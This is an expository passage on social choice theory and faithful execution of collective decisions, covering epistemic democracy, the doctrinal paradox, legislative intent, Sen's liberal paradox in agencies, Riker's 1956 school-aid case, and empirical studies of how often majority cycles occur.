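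Ingham concludes that the voting paradoxes are a greater problem for Riker's liberalism than for direct democracy. When citizens vote on policy themselves, they control it without needing a theory of how officials should respond to them. This is true of the vote itself, but someone still writes the ballot question, and the work on agendas suggests that person may have more control than most of the voters.

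### Votes as judgments about the common good

Coleman and Ferejohn also defended populism directly, and Joshua Cohen developed the defence in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). Riker assumed that a populist must define the popular will as whatever a fair voting procedure produces. If several fair procedures produce different results, the definition fails. Cohen agreed that this definition fails, but answered that virtually no populist had ever held it.

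He had in mind a view like that of the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. For Rousseau, members of an assembly vote on whether a proposed law agrees with the general will, not on whether they like it, and those who lose learn that they were mistaken about the general will. Cohen's version, which Schwartzberg quotes, has three parts: there is a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on how anyone votes, such as an account of justice or the common good; votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard; and people adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

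Condorcet had also treated votes as judgments, and he supplied the main reason to trust them. In his jury theorem, each voter chooses between two answers, one of them correct. Each is right with probability p, and one voter's mistakes are independent of another's. For an odd number of voters, n, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

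where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p at 51 per cent, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 voters about 98 per cent. If p is 49 per cent, the larger group is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Cohen therefore made the argument depend on institutions that encourage public debate and political knowledge, and on citizens who vote for what they think is right instead of what suits them. Schwartzberg reports that when Cohen wrote the article, he was already losing confidence in the idea that democracy is fundamentally a way of pooling opinions about what is right.

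On this view, disagreement between voting methods is much less alarming, because methods can disagree even when there is a right answer. We can also ask which method is most likely to find that answer. Mackie cites work by Peyton Young, who found that two methods do this very well when voters are competent and independent. They are the Borda count and the Young–Kemeny method, which selects the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' one-to-one comparisons as possible. On Malkevitch's ballots, the Borda count elects D and the Young–Kemeny method elects E. If the ballots are judgments, this leaves two serious candidates for the right answer instead of five.

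Mackie accepts that this reply refutes Riker's picture of the populist, but he doesn't think it defeats Riker's case. Riker could grant that a correct answer exists and still deny that voting leads to it. If agenda setters and tactical voters can move the result anywhere, even competent and public-spirited judgments need not produce a sound decision. Answering this objection requires showing that such distortions are small or rare, which Cohen's account of voting doesn't attempt.

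Coleman and Ferejohn allowed that some questions have no correct answer. A town choosing between a clinic and a bridge, for example, may face only a conflict of interests. In such cases, they thought, it matters that people agree on a convention for deciding, and it does no harm that another convention would have given a different result. The clerk who carries out such a decision relies on the residents' acceptance of the procedure.

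On Cohen's view, when there is a correct answer, a vote is evidence about the common good that can be wrong. This creates a new problem for faithful execution, because an official who knows more than the voters might conclude that they are mistaken and that he would serve the general will better by ignoring the result. Mackie argues that accuracy cannot settle who should decide, since reasonable people disagree about who is right. A majority vote gives each person's judgment equal weight, which is a reason for the official to follow the result even when he is confident that the majority is wrong.

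## What lawmakers' votes tell the officials who apply them, 1985 to 2017

Even an official who follows majority votes he thinks are wrong can follow them all only if they are compatible. Suppose three lawmakers face a budget deficit and vote on three demands.

| Lawmaker | No tax rise | No spending cuts | Balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
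| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

Each lawmaker has a coherent plan. Lawmaker 1 would borrow, lawmaker 2 would cut spending and lawmaker 3 would raise taxes. But if the deficit can only be closed by raising taxes or cutting spending, the finance ministry cannot meet all three demands. Whichever lawmaker's plan it follows, it will break a demand that the other two supported.

The finance ministry cannot miss the problem, but the agency in the school-aid cycle might never have noticed anything wrong, because it received a single clear statute. May's theorem doesn't help here either. Each demand is a yes-or-no question, but the answers to two of them restrict the answer to the third.

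A legislature may pass incompatible demands months apart. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine a political party whose majority votes in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise higher defence spending. In September the party must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well vote no, even if every member's views are consistent and have not changed since January.

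### The doctrinal paradox

Lawyers first noticed the pattern in courts. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it.

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
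| A | Yes | Yes | Liable |
| B | Yes | No | Not liable |
| C | No | Yes | Not liable |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not liable |

The defendant wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on the two issues and derive the verdict from the results. Officers of the court receive a clear order either way, but its content depends on the procedure.

Neither procedure always favours the defendant. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* reproduces another of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, in which an appellant should get a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. The judges grant the retrial by two to one if they vote on the verdict, but deny it if they vote on each ground separately, because a majority rejects each one.

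Majorities can even accept every reason for a decision that all the voters oppose. List and Pettit describe employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. With three employees, each may reject a different one of these claims, so that every claim passes by two to one but everyone opposes the sacrifice. A manager who acted on the votes on the three claims would impose a sacrifice that nobody wanted.

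List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that turn individuals' judgments on connected statements into group judgments, and set three conditions. The rule must accept every combination of rational individual judgments, give the same result regardless of who holds which judgments, and treat all statements alike, so that two statements with the same supporters get the same answer. No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. The theorem holds for any group of two or more people that judges at least two separate statements, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction.

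The budget example shows why. Consider the statements "taxes stay as they are", "spending stays as it is" and "at least one of them changes". Each has two supporters, so a rule that ignores both who the supporters are and which statement they support must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. So is rejecting all three, because rejecting the last means accepting that taxes and spending both stay as they are, which conflicts with rejecting the first two.

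### Ways out, and who decides

Groups do manage to act, and List and Pettit explain that they can avoid the result by giving up one of its conditions. One way is to decide some questions first and derive the answers to the rest from them. In the budget example, the lawmakers could vote on only two of the demands and derive the answer on the third.

| Demands put to the vote | What follows |
|---|---|
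| No tax rise, no spending cuts | The ministry borrows |
| No tax rise, balanced budget | The ministry cuts spending |
| No spending cuts, balanced budget | The ministry raises taxes |

Each row is consistent and matches a different lawmaker's plan. Whoever decides which questions come first has as much power as the chair who set the order of the votes on school aid. List and Pettit note that nothing in the statements themselves marks any of them as premises, and that people often disagree about which should come first.

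Another way is to require more support. If the group judges k statements and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, the accepted statements are always consistent. With three demands, each needs more than two thirds. Fewer than one third of the members oppose each accepted demand, so at least one member supports them all, and the demands are consistent because that member's views are. But none of the budget demands has more than two thirds, so the ministry would receive no instructions.

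A certain kind of agreement among members can also make the majority's views consistent, as it did with Black's single-peaked preferences. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side of the opponents. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees on every statement with the median member, whose views are consistent. The three lawmakers can't form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a demand that the other two support.

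Finally, the group can give one person authority to settle matters. List and Pettit think many companies work this way, with directors who keep the company's commitments consistent whatever the members think. If the three lawmakers pass their demands and adjourn, the finance ministry takes on this role without being appointed. It could refuse and send the demands back, but the deficit would continue while it waited, which is what lawmaker 1 wanted.

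### Congress as a "they"

More often, a statute is consistent but vague on the point officials have to decide. Judges and agencies have traditionally asked what the legislature intended. In a 1992 article, Shepsle argued that this question has no answer, because Congress is a "they", not an "it". Lupia and McCubbins report in *Lost in Translation* that he called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

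Shepsle argues that because members of Congress have different intentions, an interpreter who wants a single intent has to combine them, and majority cycles can make the result arbitrary.

Suppose that in the invented school-aid vote, the chair's order of votes produces aid to public schools only, which wins the last round by 68 to 32. The statute doesn't mention kindergartens, so the agency applying it must decide whether they qualify. Of the 68 members who voted for it, 33 wanted to support public schools and might gladly include kindergartens. The other 35 wanted no aid at all and voted for this version only to stop a larger one, so they would exclude kindergartens. The majority agreed on the text but had no common purpose that could settle the question.

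### Replies that look for a legislative will

The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins answered in 2005 that Shepsle and others had read too much into the theory. They pointed out that Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often rules fail. They also noted that a combination of members' preferences can count against a rule even if no real legislature would ever have it, such as one in which every member's favourite policy would lead to that member's own torture.

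This is right, but Lupia and McCubbins go further and write that Arrow's theorem allows a rule to meet his other conditions for all profiles but one. The theorem shows that no rule can meet them all for every profile, but it doesn't show that any rule fails for only one. Majority rule fails for more than one, since swapping two voters' rankings in a profile that produces a cycle gives another profile that also produces a cycle.

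Lupia and McCubbins's second argument concerns McKelvey's result that majority votes can lead to almost any policy. McKelvey assumes that members can propose, debate and adopt new policies without effort and know exactly what each policy will do. Lupia and McCubbins show that when changing a policy takes effort, fewer proposals can defeat it, and sometimes none can.

In the town's choice about roads and schools, the ideal points of voters A, B and C were (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4). Suppose each voter thinks a change is worth the trouble only if it brings policy at least 30 per cent closer to their ideal. If policy is at (2, 1), A is 2.24 away from it and C is 3 away. A would support only proposals within 1.57 of A's ideal, and C only those within 2.1 of C's. Their ideals are 4.47 apart, so no proposal can satisfy both. The same holds for the other pairs, so no majority would vote to replace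 (2, 1).

Lupia and McCubbins see some shared intent in this, because everyone agrees that change isn't worthwhile. But (2, 0) is also safe under the same assumption. Two different sets of council rules produced these two policies earlier, so the cost of change preserves whichever one the rules delivered. The voters' shared intention to leave the matter alone gives an official a reason not to expect new orders, but it doesn't help him interpret the old ones.

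Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, three legislators rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, which produces a cycle. If nobody is sure what x would do, and all dislike the risk so much that they rank x last, y beats both alternatives and becomes the Condorcet winner. But this result depends on the legislators' uncertainty, so an expert agency that discovers what x would do and tells them might bring the cycle back.

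The British legal scholar Richard Ekins defends the idea that a legislature can have an intent, without basing that intent on its members' combined preferences. Grinsell's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* reviews his 2012 book, *The Nature of Legislative Intent*. For Ekins, a group acts intentionally when its members pursue a common purpose through a plan they all accept. Two people making sausages have a joint intention if one grinds the meat, the other fills the casings and neither gets in the other's way. Legislators similarly share the purpose of changing the law when there is reason to, and accept majority voting and committees as the way to do it. On this view, the plan in a bill belongs to the whole legislature, including members who voted against it and members who never read it.

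On this view, the agency with the kindergarten question should ask what plan the bill contains, reading it as if one reasonable legislator had chosen it. It need not ask which members of the majority should count. Ekins therefore defends the idea of a will, but it is the legislature's will, not the people's. That will exists as soon as a bill passes, even if most voters, or most legislators, would have preferred another law.

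Ekins's account also depends on a coherent bill. He thinks legislators should change their votes when necessary to keep the group rational, which Grinsell considers very unlikely. Legislators sometimes enact contradictory provisions on purpose and leave the courts to sort them out. Ekins answers that they shouldn't. He is describing a well-formed legislature, and Grinsell objects that no real legislature meets his standard. Ekins's account would not help the finance ministry with its three demands.

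### Replies that keep a readable text

Even interpreters who don't believe in legislative intent have to read statutes, and Ekins argues that reading requires an author with intentions. Grinsell illustrates the point with a letter of recommendation that consists of the sentence "Hubert is always punctual." The reader concludes that Hubert is a poor candidate, though the words don't mean this, because the reader assumes that the writer wanted to be helpful and had nothing better to report.

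Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that legislative intent is a fiction but rejects his reason. Doerfler argues that groups can have intentions even when their members disagree. A corporation can because it has a structure for delegating decisions, but Congress has no such structure. This distinction resembles List and Pettit's observation that directors can keep a company consistent.

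In Doerfler's account, the fiction does little harm because interpreters can still read a law in context. He compares legislation to a conversation between lawmakers and those who apply or live under the law, so the relevant context is what both sides can be expected to know. Courts have instead behaved like eavesdroppers on a conversation among legislators, giving weight to procedural details that ordinary citizens never hear about. The agency would therefore ask how an informed citizen and a legislator would both understand "public schools", and would ignore the order of the votes.

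This gives the agency something to apply, but there is no will of Congress behind it. Two agencies could read the same words in good faith and still disagree about kindergartens, and on Doerfler's account Congress made no decision that would show which was right.

Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* finds the same doubt about intent in schools of interpretation that otherwise disagree. Textualists ask how a reasonable person would read the words. Their main rivals assume that reasonable legislators were pursuing reasonable purposes. Neither claims to discover what Congress actually had in mind on hard questions, but each defends its method as the better way to respect the legislature's authority.

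Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft laws, and found that they considered committee reports at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how legislators understand a bill. Manning accepts the finding but argues that no survey can establish whether the report or the text should count as the legislators' decision, since they may rely on the report and still vote for the text. Judges need a principle for choosing between the two, and the principle they choose can change what the law requires, much as the choice of voting method changed the winner in Malkevitch's election.

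The readers of a statute may be a group too. In *Applying the Rule of Law Subjectively*, Collazo argues that Arrow's theorem is no obstacle to legislative intent, because legislatures are free to violate the theorem's independence condition. He thinks the theorem is a bigger problem for appeal courts, where several judges have to agree on one reading. He argues that they can agree only by bargaining according to how strongly each feels, and so they make law while claiming to apply it. That goes too far, since judges who mostly agree have no need to bargain. But when judges divide as they did over the contract, someone has to choose how to combine their votes.

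### What agencies have to add

An agency can face similar choices even when its instructions are clear. Wills-Johnson (2008), in *Delegation or Abrogation*, considers an Australian regulator that limits the prices of monopolies such as railway owners. Parliament has told it, in effect, to bring prices closer to what competition would produce. It does this by modelling an efficient firm and forecasting its costs, but data alone do not determine the forecast.

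Wills-Johnson compares the regulator's task to continuing the series 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people would say 9, using the formula 2t − 1 for the number in position t. But adding (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)/24 to that formula leaves the first four numbers unchanged and makes the next one 10. People choose 9 because they prefer simple formulas. A regulator must likewise make assumptions that go beyond the data, and Wills-Johnson concludes that part of the social choice has moved from parliament to the agency.

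He presents this as an application of Arrow's theorem, but the number series illustrates a different problem, because even a single planner with one clear goal and no voters to satisfy would need assumptions to make a forecast. The theorem becomes relevant when several officials make different assumptions and the agency has to combine them.

### Sen's liberal paradox inside an organisation

Large agencies usually divide such decisions among specialists. In 1985 the American political scientists Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller used a theorem of Sen's to show what can go wrong. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) is about whether a group can respect individual rights and also adopt whatever everyone prefers. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read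 it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man may decide whether he reads the book, the group must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", because Prude would rather not read it, and "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", because Lewd would rather read it. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the group's preferences, which Econlib sets out in a table, form a cycle.

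Sen proved that the conflict is general. Suppose a rule must work for all possible preferences and follow unanimous ones. If at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options, the rule will produce a cycle for some combination of preferences. The proof doesn't use majority voting or Arrow's independence condition. The cycle appears even though each person's ranking is transitive. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* points out that a cycle would be unsurprising if every member of the group had the same cyclical preferences.

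Hammond and Miller saw that a bureau with authority over its own specialty is like a person with a right. Suppose a public works agency has to build a bridge. Its engineering division chooses the material, steel or concrete, and its finance division chooses the schedule, fast or slow. The engineers prefer steel but care more about a slow schedule, which leaves time for inspections. The finance officers prefer a fast schedule but care more about using concrete, which is cheaper.

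| Division | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Steel, slow | Concrete, slow | Steel, fast | Concrete, fast |
| Finance | Concrete, fast | Concrete, slow | Steel, fast | Steel, slow |

The engineers choose steel whatever the schedule, and the finance officers choose a fast schedule whatever the material. The agency therefore builds a steel bridge quickly, although both divisions would prefer to build a concrete one slowly. If someone proposes the slow concrete bridge, the engineers can use their authority to change concrete to steel. The finance officers can then use theirs to change slow to fast, so the agency ends up with the fast steel bridge again without either division exceeding its powers.

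A director who decides everything would remove the cycle. The agency's choices would then be as consistent as the director's own ranking, for the same reason that Arrow's dictatorship is consistent. An outsider might take this consistency as a sign that the agency is carrying out a definite public instruction, but it may only be carrying out one person's preferences.

The divisions could also bargain, with the engineers accepting concrete in exchange for a slow schedule, which would give both divisions a better result. But if the law requires the engineers to choose the material on grounds of safety, they would be bargaining away a judgment they are required to make.

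Gary Miller argued in the 1992 chapter *Horizontal dilemmas* that concentrating authority has its own drawback, because a dictator is good at settling conflicts among preferences but may be very bad at judging difficult questions. Machiavelli advised princes to let people tell them the truth without fear, because even an absolute ruler depends on what others know. No manager knows enough to program everyone else in a firm "as if they were robots", so specialists acquire power whether or not they have formal authority. For example, a director of public works can order a concrete bridge but has to ask the engineers whether it would stand.

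### Disagreement without a cycle

Officials can gain room to choose even when nobody's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the only issue is how strict a pollution standard should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The president's favourite is 2, the House of Representatives' is 5 and the Senate's is 7, and each prefers policies closer to its favourite. A new law needs the consent of all three, if we ignore Congress's power to override a veto.

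If the standard is anywhere from 2 to 7, no new law can change it, because any increase moves it away from the president's favourite and any decrease moves it away from the Senate's. The standard is then a structure-induced equilibrium, like the town council's policies.

Suppose an older statute set the standard in vague words that most readers took to mean 5, and the agency announces that they mean 3. The House and the Senate would both vote to restore 5, but the president would veto the bill. If the agency chose 6.5 instead, the president and the House would want a lower standard, but the Senate would refuse. The three could agree to overturn only a reading outside the range. If the agency chose 9, for example, all three would prefer 7 and could pass a law to set it there.

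The agency's freedom to set a standard depends on how far apart the president, House and Senate are. If a new president's preferred standard is 6, the protected range shrinks to between 5 and 7, and all three would agree to raise a standard of 3. Courts, budgets and the threat of dismissal can restrain an agency more tightly than new legislation does, so the range shows only what the agency can do without being overruled by statute.

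The evidence is mixed on whether more vetoes mean fewer laws. Grinsell cites W. Mark Crain's study of 49 American state legislatures in 2013–14, which found that those giving more committees a veto passed more legislation. The study measured the number of laws, not how far they moved policy, and a legislature can pass many laws on matters about which nobody with a veto disagrees.

An agency that wants to be faithful therefore can't treat the lawmakers' silence as approval, because they would also have stayed silent if it had chosen 4 or 6. Nor can it follow all their present wishes, which are divided among 2, 5 and 7, and the statute is too vague to settle the matter.

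## How often majority cycles occur: evidence gathered from 1990 to 2026

Almost all the majority cycles described so far are invented examples. They show that cycles can happen, but an official who receives an order also needs to know roughly how often the votes behind real orders form one. Riker believed that cycles had shaped some of the most important decisions in American history. Since 1990, political scientists have re-examined his cases, and others have counted cycles in large collections of ballots.

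### The school construction bill of 1956

Riker's best-known case, like Arrow's example, concerns school aid, but the dispute was over segregation rather than church schools. In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black Democrat from Harlem, proposed denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the decisions of the Supreme Court, which had ruled against segregated schools two years earlier. According to Voteview, the House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192 (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122*), then refused, by 262 to 158, to substitute the Eisenhower administration's own programme. Finally it defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194.

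Riker divided the House into three blocs and inferred how each ranked the options. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells his account.

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

Any two blocs made a majority. If these rankings are right, the House preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended bill, and the original bill to no bill. Powell's amendment would then have killed a bill that most members wanted.

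The House never voted between the original bill and no bill, because the amendment had replaced the original. Members may also have voted tactically on the amendment. The two recorded majorities are therefore consistent with at least three accounts of what members wanted.

| Account | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Members voted sincerely, and a majority preferred the original bill to no bill | None |
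| A majority preferred the original bill to both alternatives, but some opponents of aid backed the amendment to kill it | Original bill |
| A majority preferred no bill even to the original | No bill |

An official who took the result as the House's considered rejection of school aid would be right only on the last account.

Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, explains that Riker at first gave two possible explanations, a natural cycle or tactical voting by opponents of aid. Riker later dropped the natural cycle and revised his estimates of members' preferences. He then had to explain why members who wanted both aid and desegregation did not protect the bill by voting against the Powell amendment. He answered that their constituents would not have understood such a vote. Mackie replies that when the same issues came up in 1957, the same members did vote tactically against a desegregation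 amendment.

Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie in 2003 also disputed the claim on which every version of Riker's story depends, that most southern Democrats supported the original bill. Later votes give them some support. Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, recount that in 1957 the House killed a school-aid bill without the Powell amendment by 208 to 203. In 1960 it adopted another Powell amendment by 218 to 181 (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*) and still passed the amended bill, by 206 to 189. But the 1957 vote is weak evidence of what the House wanted in 1956, because an election came between the two votes and three members changing sides would have saved the 1957 bill.

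Clinton and Meirowitz tested whether members saw the amendment as fatal. If they did, a vote for it in 1956 was in effect a vote for no bill, and a statistical model that places the amended bill and no bill at the same point on a policy map should fit the voting record well. The model, which used 173,598 individual votes from three successive Houses, fitted much worse than one that let the two outcomes differ, though Republicans came closest to the pattern that tactical voting would produce. The test assumes that members' preferences stayed fixed from 1955 to 1960. It also concerns only what members foresaw, so if they failed to see that the amendment would sink the bill, that weakens Riker's claim of manipulation but not his claim that there was a natural cycle.

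Private records provide more direct evidence on the missing comparison. Party leaders in Congress poll their own members before important votes. These "whip counts" sort members into categories such as yes, leaning yes and undecided (Evans 2011, *Growing the Vote*). The leaders keep the answers confidential, so members have less reason to take positions just to please voters. Evans and colleagues found the Democratic count for the 1956 bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, enough southern Democrats supported or leaned towards the original bill for it to have passed comfortably.

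The whip count suggests that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, although a promise to a party leader isn't a vote and some of those leaning yes might have changed their minds. Clinton and Meirowitz found little sign that the majority for the amendment voted tactically. Together with the final vote, these findings make a real cycle the most likely of the three accounts, though Riker had by then given that account up.

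### Looking for other killer amendments

One probable cycle is weak evidence of how common cycles are. Finocchiaro and Jenkins therefore searched all House roll calls from 1953 to 2004 for "killer amendments", which turn a bill with majority support into one without it. If everyone votes sincerely, this requires a cycle among the original bill, the amended bill and the existing law.

The House defeated 134 measures on final passage in those 52 years, 26 of them after adopting an amendment by recorded vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins checked whether the amendment had brought in a second issue and split members along new lines. Of the 20 cases that passed an initial test, they classed only Powell's as a likely killer amendment, seven as possible and twelve as unlikely. After reading accounts of the debates, they settled on five probable killer amendments, including Powell's.

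Five cases in half a century is very few, but the method misses some kinds of cases. Before the 1970s, the House did not record individual votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, where it does most of its amending. If party leaders hold back a bill because they expect a killer amendment, there is no roll call to examine. A cycle can also occur without killing a bill, as in the invented school-aid vote, where two of the chair's three agendas produced a law.

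### Lincoln's election

Riker also relied heavily on the presidential election of 1860. Abraham Lincoln won with just under 40 per cent of the popular vote. Stephen Douglas, the northern Democrat, had about 29.5 per cent; John Breckinridge, the southern Democrat, had 18.1; and John Bell of the Constitutional Union party had 12.6.

Douglas might have beaten Lincoln in 1860 under another voting rule. In a one-to-one popular vote, he would have needed about two thirds of the people who voted for Breckinridge or Bell. He would probably have had their support, since most lived in slave states and feared Lincoln, and for the same reason he would probably have won a Borda count. But Breckinridge's supporters had just broken with Douglas over slavery, and nobody asked voters for a second choice, so every such result depends on rankings that historians have filled in. These results also ignore the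 Electoral College, which Lincoln would have won even if his opponents had united behind one candidate in every state.

In *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, another chapter of his 2003 book, Mackie calls Riker's study of the election erroneous and objects that Riker's closing case against populism depends on it. The election is decent evidence that plurality voting can elect someone when a majority would have preferred a rival, but it is poor evidence for a cycle, because inferring a cycle requires several guesses about majority preferences to all be right.

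### Mackie's case against cycles

These rebuttals are part of Mackie's general argument in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He went through the historical cases that Riker and his followers had published and argued that in each one the manipulation either did not happen or lacked good evidence. In *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), Dowding calls this the finest part of the book, though he thinks Mackie is weaker on theory. Dowding also notes the critics' complaint that Riker's school had found only a dozen or so examples in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie accepts that politicians try to manipulate agendas, but says nobody has shown them succeeding.

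The Powell case suggests some caution about that verdict. The whip count became public in the same year as Mackie's book, and it supports a claim that he and others had rejected for lack of evidence. A cycle is hard to prove unless somebody records all three comparisons, so the short list of proven cases could mean either that cycles are rare or that they are hard to document.

Mackie's second argument doesn't depend on archives. Shepsle and Weingast had found that an agenda setter facing voters who look ahead cannot reach a policy that the status quo covers. Mackie argued in a 2009 review of the evidence that the uncovered region, made up of policies that no other policy covers, is small and central when voters' favourites cluster around the middle, and that it shrinks as the number of voters grows. William Bianco and colleagues re-examined earlier laboratory experiments on majority voting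 and found that 93 per cent of the outcomes fell in the uncovered region, as the theory predicted. However, some of those experiments had large uncovered regions, so outcomes were more likely to fall inside them by chance. The region can also be larger in a polarised legislature such as the US Congress.

### What ranked ballots show

For mass electorates, Mackie relies on *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), in which Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reconstructed voters' preferences from national election surveys and other data. They found cycles absent or negligible. They thought a sample was more likely to misidentify the majority's favourite than an electorate was to lack one.

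In a 2014 review of 37 studies covering 265 elections, large and small, Adrian van Deemen found cycles in 25 elections, or 9.4 per cent. The figure is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if they have found a cycle in it.

Collections of complete ballots avoid that bias, and they have grown quickly. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (February 2026) is one of several recent studies to use ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States, and it describes the literature as rapidly expanding. In January 2026, Todd and Volić reported these counts in *BallotRank*.

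| Ballots | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | About 26 per cent |

Across the three countries, 16 of 1,936 contests (less than 1 per cent) lacked a Condorcet winner. The American set includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, but the rest filled public offices.

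Both American exceptions were close. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. About 10,000 people voted. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way, Arab would have beaten every other candidate. In an Oakland school board election in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In both elections, voters split almost evenly on one of the comparisons, whereas in the invented cycle over school aid, at least 65 voters out of 100 preferred another option to whichever one won.

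The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the polls without one had ties instead of cycles, because small groups often divide evenly. Even so, votes in a committee or regulatory board have more in common with these polls than with a mayoral election, and bodies of that size decide much of what officials carry out.

A Condorcet winner can still lose an election. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, a majority preferred Andy Montroll to each other candidate. The city eliminated the lowest candidate round by round, which elected Bob Kiss, and a plurality count would have elected Kurt Wright. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first.

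### The 8.8 per cent benchmark

Writers on cycles often quote a theoretical rate of 8.8 per cent. It comes from a model called the impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Three voters can rank three options without ties in 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, ways. A cycle can run in two directions, and the three rankings that make it up can belong to the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cycles, or 5.6 per cent. As voters are added, the rate rises towards

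1 − 3 × [1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π] ≈ 0.088.

The square brackets contain the chance that one particular option beats both of its rivals, which is 30.4 per cent. It would be one quarter if the option's two contests were independent, but they have a correlation of 1/3, because a voter who ranks the option first helps it in both contests and a voter who ranks it last hurts it in both. Only one option can beat both others, so the three chances add up to 91.2 per cent, and the remaining 8.8 per cent is the chance of a cycle. With five options, the average number in the American elections Todd and Volić studied, the model gives a chance of about 25 per cent that no option beats all the others.

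It describes an electorate with no leanings, so it isn't a forecast. In such an electorate chance decides every contest, even with millions of voters. Real electorates do have leanings, and even a slight one can outweigh chance. Todd and Volić's American contests averaged 70,794 voters. If each voter had a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B, A would lead by about 1,416 votes on average, while chance would typically shift the lead by only about 266, so A would almost always win. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, call uniform models of this kind highly unrealistic, and cite Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann's assessment that nobody proposed them as descriptions of actual elections.

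Mackie writes that the slightest departure from the model makes cycles less likely as the electorate grows. That is true when opinion leans towards a consistent order, but when it leans towards a cycle, adding voters makes a cycle more likely. For example, a large electorate drawn at random from a population divided like the 35, 33 and 32 school-aid voters would produce a majority cycle almost every time.

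The rate of majority cycles in a simulation depends on what its designers assume. *Map of Elections* (2024) reports that 264 of 480 artificial elections, generated from many different models, had a Condorcet winner. Nearly all the elections generated under some models had a Condorcet winner, but under the impartial culture, with 100 candidates, only one did. We need real ballots to determine which assumptions fit.

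### Whether discussion helps

Black's result suggests that one reason real electorates might avoid cycles is that their preferences may be close to single-peaked. Several defenders of democracy have hoped that discussion would lead people to agree on a single dimension along which to arrange the options, even if they still disagree about which option is best.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing papers, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. For each poll they found the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line. Among the invented school-aid voters that share is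 68 per cent, because the 32 supporters of parochial schools have rankings that don't fit that line.

The share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned most. Substantive agreement did not generally increase, so participants were not simply converging on one answer.

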